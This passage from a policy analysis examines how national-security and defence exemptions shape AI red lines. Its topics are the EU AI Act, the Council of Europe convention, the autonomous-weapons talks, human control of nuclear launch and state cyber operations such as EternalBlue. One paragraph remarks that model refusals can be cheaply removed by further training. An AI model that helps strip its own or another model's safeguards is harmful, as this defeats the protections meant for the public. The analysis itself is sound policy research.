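In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court went on to let governments require general data storage for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, provided that a court or an independent body can review the order. France remained bound by EU law but still got much of what it wanted. The AI Act could have taken the same approach to its red lines, applying them to national security with conditional exceptions. That would have required review by someone outside the security services, and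 the governments in the Council preferred an exclusion without such review.

### Has any government used it?

There is no publicly documented case of a government invoking Article 2(3) to avoid one of the bans. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, looked for national-security claims across Europe and found several, but none relied on this clause.

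Hungary is the example that comes up most often. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches, made attending a banned march a petty offence, and let the police use facial recognition to identify participants. Prabu and Wisniak think this may directly breach Article 5. They work for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, one of three groups asking the Commission to challenge Hungary over the law, so they are a party to the dispute. But they record that Hungary had not invoked the national-security exemption.

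The Hungarian dispute is about law enforcement, which the Act covers, because the police were to identify people in order to fine them. The Act allows live facial recognition of suspects only for listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, and attending a march falls far below that threshold. Hungary's better defence would be that the ban covers only "real-time" identification, whereas its system compares pictures afterwards. If Hungary invoked national security, it would have to argue that a march could seriously destabilise the country's fundamental structures.

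France similarly allowed AI-equipped cameras to watch for abnormal behaviour in crowds at the 2024 Paris Olympics, and justified them as public security. Spain offers a clearer example of how broadly a government can interpret national security, although the case began before the AI Act and concerned a different law. Since 2017 Spain has used a program called BOSCO to decide who gets discounts on electricity bills. When the civic group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, the government refused and cited national security. The Supreme Court rejected that reason in 2025, seven years after the request, and ordered the government to give access.

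The absence of cases under the Act is weak evidence that governments are using the exclusion sparingly. They do not have to report its use, and most of the systems concerned would be secret anyway. The bans have also hardly been tested, so governments have had little need of an exemption from them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the bans began to apply, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

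### Civil rules that reach armies anyway

Some defence specialists think the exclusion protects armies less than it appears to. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Cheverton (2025) accepts that the AI Act could never have applied directly to the military because the EU lacks the authority. But she calls such boundaries "porous", since armies and civilians buy much the same technology from the same companies. She expects civil rules to affect defence in three ways.

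First, EU rules could affect exempt military and intelligence uses through the market. Few companies make the most capable general-purpose models, and if the rules lead one of them to change or withhold a model, its military customers may lose the version they wanted. Limits on police technology could have a similar effect. A company that can no longer sell a surveillance tool to police forces has fewer customers to share the cost of developing it, and may charge the intelligence services more or drop the product.

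Courts may also apply civil law to an army's AI systems when it hires staff, signs contracts or runs bases at home, although most disputes about AI on the battlefield fall under the law of armed conflict. Finally, compliance costs money and can expose secrets. A defence tool may be exempt from registration while the commercial model it is built on is not, so an adversary could learn something about the tool from the register.

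Cheverton offers this as a warning to defence ministries and urges them to take part in debates about civil regulation. The study's sponsor, PrimerAI, sells AI to defence customers and has an interest in that advice. For someone who wants red lines, the same facts are mildly encouraging. If a civil law made every developer remove a model's ability to help design nerve agents, an army that bought the standard product would get a model without that ability, even if the army were exempt from the law.

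Vogiatzoglou reaches a related conclusion by considering the companies that sell AI systems. A company that wants to serve both the police and the intelligence services must build two versions of its system, unless it applies the Act to everything. She doubts that a version made only for national security would be profitable, and suggests that the exclusion may prove to be more of a power play than a workable rule.

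This probably holds for small purchases and common tools. It holds much less well where the exempt version is cheap to make. A separate tank engine requires a factory, but a developer can remove a model's refusals with some further training, at a tiny fraction of what the model cost. A large defence ministry can easily pay for that, or do the work itself if it has the weights. Shared suppliers would then extend a civil ban to the armies that buy off the shelf, and would do little about the few that can afford to order something else. (The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about a supplier that refused such an order.)

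### The Council of Europe: national security and defence apart

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. It requires states to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not list banned practices and only asks states to consider whether some uses need a ban.

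Article 3 of the convention treats national security and national defence in separate paragraphs. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention, and the article attaches no condition to this exclusion.

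The difference is partly historical. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work, in nearly the same words as the AI convention, so the convention's drafters could not have regulated armies. The statute has no such rule for intelligence services, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled on their surveillance for decades. Vogiatzoglou finds the AI convention's national-security paragraph hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope.

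A government whose intelligence service uses AI to sort through intercepted calls may choose whether to apply the AI convention to this work. If it declines, it avoids the convention's duties to document the system and assess its risks. It is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so someone whose calls were intercepted can complain to the European Court of Human Rights that the surveillance breached their privacy. The AI convention does not cover an army's use of AI to pick targets, which is limited mainly by the law of armed conflict.

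The condition attached to the convention's national-security exemption adds no new obligation, because it refers only to duties that states already have. But it does require a government that leaves its security services out of the convention to accept that other law binds them, which Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not. In a red line on AI-assisted weapons, an equivalent clause could exempt defence laboratories while recording that the biological and chemical weapons conventions apply to everything they do with the model. This would be better than an exemption that did not mention those conventions, but it would not help an inspector find out what the laboratories were doing.

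The convention is also evidence that an exclusion is not enough to bring states in. Its signatories obtained a full exclusion for defence and a near-complete one for national security, but they were slow to ratify. The convention enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and seven others signed on the first day, but a year later, in September 2025, the convention still did not have enough ratifications.

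### The UN bodies: a narrower gap

The UN General Assembly limited its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue to "the non-military domain", without mentioning national security. Read literally, this scope is wider than that of the European texts, because surveillance software used by a civilian intelligence agency or a police force is not obviously military.

The exclusion also matters less because neither body can forbid anything. The panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue brings governments and others together for discussion, first in Geneva in 2026 and then in New York in 2027. States wanted armed forces left out even of these bodies, perhaps partly because military AI already had its own forums. Governments that refuse to let a scientific panel write about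 their military AI are unlikely to volunteer it for inspection.

The proposed red lines are awkward to apply when only the customer changes. The panel could report that a commercial model gives users real help in designing a pathogen. But if a defence ministry then licensed the same model for its own laboratories, the panel would have no mandate to ask what the ministry did with it.

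## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch: red lines aimed at armed forces

A ban on autonomous weapons that exempted defence, as Europe's AI laws do, would cover almost nothing. Governments that want to keep these weapons therefore seek leeway in the definition of the weapon, lists of permitted systems, their own approval procedures and the rules of the international talks on the subject. Those talks have run for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the parties agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not agree that it would be binding.

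### A definition that few weapons meet

In 2022 China gave the talks a working paper that divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which it would ban, and "acceptable" ones, which it would regulate. It lists five features of an unacceptable weapon:

- it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill;
- no human intervenes in its task or controls it at any stage;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
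- it kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target;
- it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper calls the list open-ended, but the list reads most naturally as a description of one weapon with all five features. Few commanders would want such a weapon, since it would endanger their own troops as much as the enemy. A weapon would fall outside the description if it had an off switch, a fixed list of targets, or software that does not change in use. A drone that hunts any soldier it finds along a given trench without human approval, but that its operator can recall, has only the first two features.

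China says acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the law of armed conflict and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The suspension requirement could rule out a drone that loses its radio link, though it would not rule out one whose operator could have stopped an attack but did not know it was under way.

A ban limited to weapons with China's five features would not cover any of the drones armies are already buying that find their own targets. There is still a respectable argument for a definition this narrow, because everyone might accept it. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but not other military lasers that might blind someone by accident, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. Armies had little use for a weapon that only blinds, however, and they already want drones that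 find their own targets.

The CCW's expert group, which met from 2024 to 2026, chose a much wider definition. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, covers any combination of weapon and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening, whether or not it has an off switch. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on 4 September 2026 that the definition in the final wording depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Under a purpose test, a navy could have argued that its gun was a defensive system with an autonomous mode added.

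The final wording still leaves room for some drone attacks. If officers spot a particular column of tanks and send a drone to attack it, the drone seems to fall outside the definition on the chairman's reading, because the officers chose the targets. If they tell it to attack any tank it finds in a valley, it falls inside the definition, because the drone selects which tanks to hit.

China conceded little by joining the consensus on this wording, because the definition only settles what the talks are about and bans nothing.

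### The Red Cross proposal: some weapons banned, others limited

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and takes part in the talks as an observer, wants a two-tier treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could still use other autonomous weapons, with limits on where, for how long and against what.

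The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use or location, so unlike a missile, they can return to being civilian. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon that learned to recognise the bus while it carried soldiers might destroy it later with children aboard.

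Missile and ship defences therefore fall in the permitted tier. Crews often cannot respond in time without automation. If a missile flying at 900 metres a second appears over the horizon 25 km from a warship, the crew have about 28 seconds to detect it, identify it and shoot it down, and several missiles may arrive together. Navies have had guns that can do this automatically since about 1980. A treaty banning them would lead to sailors' deaths without any humanitarian gain, and the ICRC does not ask for such a ban.

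The permitted tier covers more than defence, however. It includes a drone that crosses a border to look for enemy radars, because the rule depends on the target, not on which side started the fighting. It also allows attacks on targets with people inside, so an autonomous weapon could lawfully destroy a tank with four soldiers in it, but not attack the same soldiers after they climbed out.

The ICRC draws the line at autonomous weapons that target people because people can surrender or be wounded, and the law then forbids attacking them. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of breaking that rule. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire weapons built to recognise human beings. This second argument is persuasive, but it also applies to some weapons the ICRC would permit. A drone that recognises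 tanks may need only new software to recognise people, so a permitted weapon can become a banned one without any visible change.

Negotiators moved away from the ICRC's position over successive drafts. The May and December 2025 drafts limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The July 2026 draft no longer had that limit and did not ban weapons that target people. It banned the use of weapons whose effects no one can anticipate and limit as the law requires, but the final report in September dropped that ban too.

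### Directive 3000.09: approval instead of prohibition

The United States has relied on its own procedure, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard differs from meaningful human control because a commander might exercise appropriate judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

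The directive does not prohibit any type of weapon. It sets out a path to approval:

1. Engineers test the weapon in realistic conditions, and lawyers review whether it is lawful.
2. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it.
3. Before troops receive it, they must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research.
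4. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review.

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, provided they aim at objects;
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
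- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

A lighter procedure is sensible in these cases, and the second group is close to what the ICRC would allow. But the ICRC's rule would bar any official from approving a weapon that finds and attacks people on its own, while under the directive three officials could approve it, or one could waive their review. The table applies the three approaches to hypothetical weapons, each of which an operator can switch off or recall.

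| Weapon | China's 2022 paper | ICRC | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a sailor's supervision | Acceptable | Allowed, within limits | No senior review |
| Drone that searches an area for military radars and attacks them | Acceptable | Allowed, within limits | Senior review, unless waived |
| Drone that hunts soldiers | Probably acceptable | Banned | Senior review, unless waived |

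The procedure is valuable because it makes named officials responsible for a decision, and few other countries have published anything as detailed. But the reviews are internal, and another government cannot find out from the directive what the Pentagon has approved or waived. The department can also rewrite the directive without anyone's approval, although a 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees of Congress of changes within 30 days. Contract terms that OpenAI published in February 2026 still cited the 2023 version. The directive was looser than Anthropic's contract limits, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons.

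Russia also wants national discretion, and has said so more openly. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate accepted that humans must control autonomous weapons but said that states should decide the "forms and methods" of control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records the remark. If each state may define control, a treaty that requires it will permit whatever each army already does.

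### What the experts agreed, and what they cut

The expert group had thirty days of formal meetings over three years to write the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. On the afternoon of the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that US and Russian objections might still prevent agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus that evening, 4 September.

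The report defines the weapons and affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them. It requires control and human judgment to ensure that their use complies with that law, and lists measures to reduce risks during development and use. It also affirms that people remain accountable for what the weapons do. The American delegate praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgment as important advances. The definition was real progress, since the group had failed for years to agree on one.

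Norway, Ireland and Brazil regretted the loss of requirements that the weapons be reliable and predictable and that investigators be able to trace the weapons' actions. Norway also regretted losing a rule that a human must authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland had wanted modified weapons to undergo a new legal review. Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations", without naming them, for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute.

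Delegations disagreed even over single words. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, records in den Bosch explaining why he had deleted one paragraph. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He could find no verb that everyone would accept, so he left the paragraph's subject for later negotiations.

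The ICRC concluded that the report mostly restates general principles and does not give weapon designers and soldiers the practical guidance they need. For example, a designer who reads that a weapon requires human judgment still does not know how many drones one operator may supervise.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia argues that no new prohibition is needed. Its delegate said in September that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons and that he saw no convincing reason to add restrictions in advance. He also said such weapons could reduce the harm of war. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and it may kill fewer bystanders if it aims more accurately than a frightened soldier. American officials made similar arguments in earlier rounds of the talks.

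The argument from defence is stronger now than when the talks began. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that can finish an attack alone after losing its link is useful to any army, but especially to one short of soldiers and trying to stop an invasion. A treaty that required a live human link until impact would protect an aggressor with good jammers. India made the point more generally in September when it reminded the other parties that they "inhabit different security realities".

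Singapore's delegate called a binding treaty the gold standard in principle, but objected that it would hardly be effective if the states that build and use the weapons did not join.

Campaigners can use the experts' own report to answer Russia's argument that existing law is enough. Brazil complained that the final text failed to acknowledge one of the basic existing rules, the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. States that thought the rule already bound them had little reason to object to including it.

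Türkiye's statement on 4 September suggests one reason for objecting. Türkiye, like the United States and Israel, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the most detailed rules on indiscriminate attacks. It insisted that the report must not make those rules binding on states that never accepted them. Governments that say existing law is sufficient are therefore not all referring to the same law. Türkiye also placed on record that human control need not be constant or direct, and that weapons may act on their own to protect themselves within a mission a human has authorised.

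Existing law is also addressed mainly to people who plan and carry out attacks. They must distinguish soldiers from civilians and cancel an attack that would do disproportionate harm. Anews, a Turkish news channel, notes that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. This makes the duty to cancel hard to carry out, because the user may learn of an attack only after it has happened. New rules could limit the area and time in which a weapon may search, so that the commander's judgment at launch is still valid at impact. Such limits could still allow a Ukrainian drone to fly the last kilometre without its pilot's control.

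### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties meet every five years to review the treaty, and supporters of a ban had planned for the meeting in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a proposal to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency.

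In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The ICRC counted 163 states in support. A year earlier Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, had reported 156 votes for a milder resolution. The General Assembly's final text of that resolution asked the CCW's members to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations".

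A state can vote for "an instrument" without supporting a treaty. Stop Killer Robots told Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, that 130 countries supported binding rules and about a dozen opposed them. More than 95 spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. The United States supported the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but voted against the one in 2025.

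IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the German news agency DPA, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference by demanding that observers, such as the ICRC and campaigners, speak only at the end, and that no other state backed it. Citing the American broadcaster NPR, the article also reports that the United States proposed to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines. Russian objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings during the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

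The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, explained that the text uses a softer verb than "negotiate" because some delegations had objected to that word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will again decide by consensus.

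Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", Anews reported, and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the new mandate is for an instrument itself rather than just elements of one, but a government that opposes a treaty gave up nothing by accepting it. Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

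Press accounts disagree about who prevented a stronger result. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the *Guardian*, says that Russia led the opposition and deliberately obstructed, while American diplomats looked for wording that all could accept. It says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, and that China was open to a new protocol. NPR, by contrast, listed France and Germany among at least fifty countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

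The national statements from September settle part of this:

- **Russia** opposed new prohibitions in plain terms, though it supported further talks.
- **Türkiye** said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.
- **The United States** asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, and did not mention a treaty.
- **France** said that the next mandate could be one to negotiate, but that it would work towards whatever everyone accepted.
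- **Germany** wanted a "meaningful instrument" and did not say whether it should bind anyone.
- **China** asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate".

France and Germany were therefore less committed to a treaty than NPR's list implies, and France was less opposed than the *Guardian* reported. China may have genuinely supported a protocol, but it promised nothing in its September statement. These statements came two months before the conference, and positions may have shifted in between. Stop Killer Robots complained that observers could not attend many of the November discussions, so the decisive objections may never appear in any public record.

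When decisions require consensus, a government can block a proposed rule just by saying that more discussion would be useful. It does not have to ask for an exemption or justify one in public. If the rule were put to a vote, the government would at least have to oppose it openly.

The rule does help keep the countries whose armies have the most autonomous weapons in the talks. South Korea and South Africa both warned in September against moving the subject to another forum, although South Africa wants a treaty and South Korea only asked to continue the talks. Supporters of a treaty could still take the subject to the General Assembly, which decides by majority, or hold their own conference, as supporters of the landmine treaty did. Either way, they could have a text within a year or two, but the United States and Russia would probably not sign it.

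### Human control of nuclear launch

Nuclear launch should be the easiest red line for governments to accept, since a leader has little to gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had promised more broadly in 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision.

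The Lima statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, and it applies to their own armed forces without exemption. It is a single sentence that does not define control or provide a means of verification. As far as outsiders can tell, neither government had to change anything to comply.

A year later the General Assembly considered a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect an attack, advise leaders and carry their orders to the forces. It called for human control and oversight of such systems when they include AI. More than 110 states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained.

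These governments could have voted this way without wanting a machine to launch missiles. The resolution covered the whole chain of command, while the Lima statement covered only the final decision, and governments do want AI in the earlier steps. Software could compare satellite images and radar tracks faster than a human crew, giving a president more time to think, and it might catch a false alarm that tired officers would miss. A nuclear state may also object to the UN discussing its most secret systems, whatever the resolution says.

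But human control of the last step is a much weaker safeguard if a machine has shaped everything before it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had grounds for doubt because he knew that the system was new and had faults. An officer who has only a few minutes, and whose AI system has been correct for ten years, may approve its warning without really checking it. If the warning were wrong, the president would then decide whether to launch on the basis of the machine's error, while still complying fully with the Lima statement.

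A few strategists would go further and automate part of the launch itself. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles might soon leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an automated system that would detect an attack and direct a response the president had chosen in advance. In their view, an enemy has less reason to strike first if killing the country's leaders would not prevent retaliation. The argument is coherent, but it depends on the warning being accurate, and in 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack.

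A red line on nuclear launch would be harder to verify than almost any other. No nuclear state will let a foreign inspector read the software that carries its launch orders, because the inspector would learn how to disable it. States could still tell each other which decisions they reserve for people, or agree that a human must check every attack warning against an independent source, but they would have to trust each other to do as they said.

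## State cyber operations: banning a capability that governments use

Governments debate autonomous weapons in public but say much less about breaking into other countries' computers, which their intelligence services and military cyber units do routinely. The proposed red line on AI cyberattacks would barely affect this work. It forbids the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous systems, so a state could still build, keep and use one.

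### What "uncontrolled release" leaves to states

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests a ban on the uncontrolled release of "cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", meaning services such as power, water and hospitals. An agency that keeps such an agent on its own secure computers has not released it. If its officers later send the agent into the network of a power company in another country, they can say they controlled the release.

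The wording is less clear where the campaign lists what the ban must cover at minimum. The list includes carrying out an autonomous attack on well-defended infrastructure from start to finish, and finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. States could do both, and neither item mentions release, so a campaigner could argue that the ban covers government attacks too. A government lawyer would answer that the list only illustrates the main clause, which is about release. The lawyer's reading seems stronger, though diplomats could settle the point by changing a few words.

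The IDAIS Beijing statement is stricter because it bans the capability itself, whoever owns the system. It says that no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

| Case | Campaign's wording | Beijing wording |
|---|---|---|
| An agency keeps an AI agent that could black out a city, and never runs it | Allowed | Banned |
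| The agency uses the agent to black out an enemy city | Unclear, probably allowed | Banned |
| The agency uses a model that finds flaws but cannot carry out an attack alone | Allowed | Allowed |
| A company publishes the agent for anyone to download | Banned | Banned |

The Beijing wording also has a gap, in the word "autonomously". An agency could have an officer approve each step and claim that its system never acts alone. But a system is still able to act alone if it needs approval only because its owners added that requirement.

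Enforcement would be harder. IDAIS proposed that governments register the most capable models, and that countries lose access to global markets if an international audit finds their rules too weak. This could put pressure on a company, but not on an intelligence service that trains its own model, because it has nothing to sell.

Experts have since focused on the spread of these capabilities rather than on their possession. At a later IDAIS meeting, in London, scientists warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some "state-level" capabilities for cyberattack, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They asked states to cooperate against this proliferation. The term "state-level" implies that states already have these capabilities. The Future Society records that participants at the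 Athens Roundtable counted automated attack planning among the unacceptable risks. But the cyber red lines they discussed concerned outside models' access to sensitive data and secret communication between AI systems, and neither would stop a government from attacking a foreign power grid.

### Why governments would refuse the stricter wording

Intelligence services and cyber commands work continuously, partly because cyber capabilities expire much faster than missiles, which can deter from their silos for decades. A software company can repair a flaw overnight. Officers must also get into a network long before the crisis in which they might need it. US Cyber Command has described its approach since 2018 as "persistent engagement", and Britain's National Cyber Force says it carries out operations daily.

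Some of these operations are easy to defend. In 2016 Cyber Command broke into accounts and servers that the Islamic State used for propaganda, and deleted material or locked members out. The alternatives were to bomb the people running the accounts and servers or to leave the propaganda online. A government that could do such work faster with AI would want a good reason to give up that capability.

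Defenders also need to find flaws before attackers do, so organisations hire "red teams" to break into their systems and then repair the weaknesses. The Beijing wording could deny these teams their best tools. However, this argument supports a narrower exemption than a cyber command would want. A hospital can find and repair a flaw without an AI system that can carry out a whole attack unaided. Red teams sometimes need such a system to learn whether anyone would notice an attack, but they could run it on networks whose owners have agreed. The need for defensive testing therefore does not justify exempting attacks on other networks, such as somebody else's power grid.

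The case against a wider exemption is that states have caused much of the worst damage so far. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* predicts that UN efforts will have limited effect as long as the main AI cyber powers are unwilling to accept real constraints, and gives China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as examples. American policy in 2026 gives no reason to exclude the United States from that group.

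### Rules that states already accept

In 2015, experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Under one, states should not carry out cyber activity "contrary to [their] obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services. Under others, states should prevent the spread of malicious tools and encourage people to report security flaws.

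The norm on infrastructure does not restrict spying or the possession of hacking tools. Governments also disagree about which attacks break international law, and the norm does not settle this. In February 2024 the United States and its allies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American energy, water and transport networks, sometimes for at least five years, to prepare for disruption in a crisis. China denied it. Hackers who entered the networks but damaged nothing would arguably have complied with the norm's wording.

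Attackers have also ignored the norm. On 23 December 2015, the day the UN General Assembly called on states to follow the experts' report, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denied responsibility. States have reaffirmed the norms several times since and agreed in 2025 on a permanent UN forum to discuss them, but have not made them binding.

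Export controls are more precise. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 the members extended these controls to equipment and software for creating, delivering or directing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's protections, and to the technology for developing it. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a vulnerability in its product.

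The Wassenaar members responded in December 2017 by exempting vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls. A researcher in Berlin can now send a company in California details of a flaw in its product without a licence, while a company that sells spyware to a foreign police force still needs one. These are good exceptions because they cover specific defensive activities rather than everyone who claims to be a defender. They would be a sensible starting point for an AI red line. But Wassenaar controls only exports, so it does not limit what a member's own agencies build or use, and China is not a member.

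Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the market for commercial hacking tools. More than twenty states have supported its voluntary 2025 code of practice, under which governments should buy and use these tools lawfully, precisely and under oversight. The code treats some government use as legitimate. Unlike Wassenaar, it includes a restraint on state use, but it mainly covers tools that governments buy, and the largest cyber powers build much of what they use.

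### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States has a formal procedure for deciding which software flaws it may keep secret. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process applies when a federal agency learns of a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, often called a zero-day. The White House published its charter in November 2017. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The secretariat informs the other members, which include the CIA and the departments of commerce, homeland security and state.
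2. Members with an interest argue for telling the maker or for keeping the flaw. They consider how widely people use the software, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, and what intelligence it could bring in.
3. A review board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker, who can repair the flaw. Otherwise agencies may use it in secret, and the board reconsiders the decision every year.

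This exemption has an internal review. The government asks everyone else to report security flaws but reserves the right to withhold those it finds, and the officials who protect banks and hospitals vote each time it wants to do so. Few other governments have published anything similar.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether the government discloses software flaws or keeps them secret, works. According to the first unclassified report on its results, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years. The report does not include the number kept secret. The process's charter also lets agreements with contractors and foreign partners restrict what the review board can disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for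 review because it had not bought the technical details.

The best reason to keep a software flaw secret is that nobody else is likely to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-days in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discover about 6 per cent of a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent. The true rate is uncertain because the two studies used different collections of flaws. AI should raise it, because rival services that run similar models on the same software will tend to find the same flaws. A model that finds more flaws for the NSA therefore also increases the risk of keeping each one secret.

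Under the process, the board also reviews flaws one at a time. An agency could use a capable model to find more flaws in a week than the board can discuss, and the charter does not require the board to review the model itself.

### EternalBlue: an exempt capability escapes

In April 2017 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published stolen hacking tools, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. The NSA has not publicly confirmed this. Microsoft released a patch in March, a month before the leak.

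Other governments' hackers soon used it, according to the American and British governments. In May an attack called WannaCry spread to at least 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Both governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed in June, starting in Ukraine and spreading to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion and blamed the Russian military. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility.

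Former NSA employees told the *Post* that EternalBlue had produced exceptional intelligence while it stayed secret. Many victims could have protected themselves by installing Microsoft's patch, but far fewer unpatched computers would have remained in 2017 if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier. The people harmed by the NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret, such as English hospital patients, had no part in that decision and could not have known about it.

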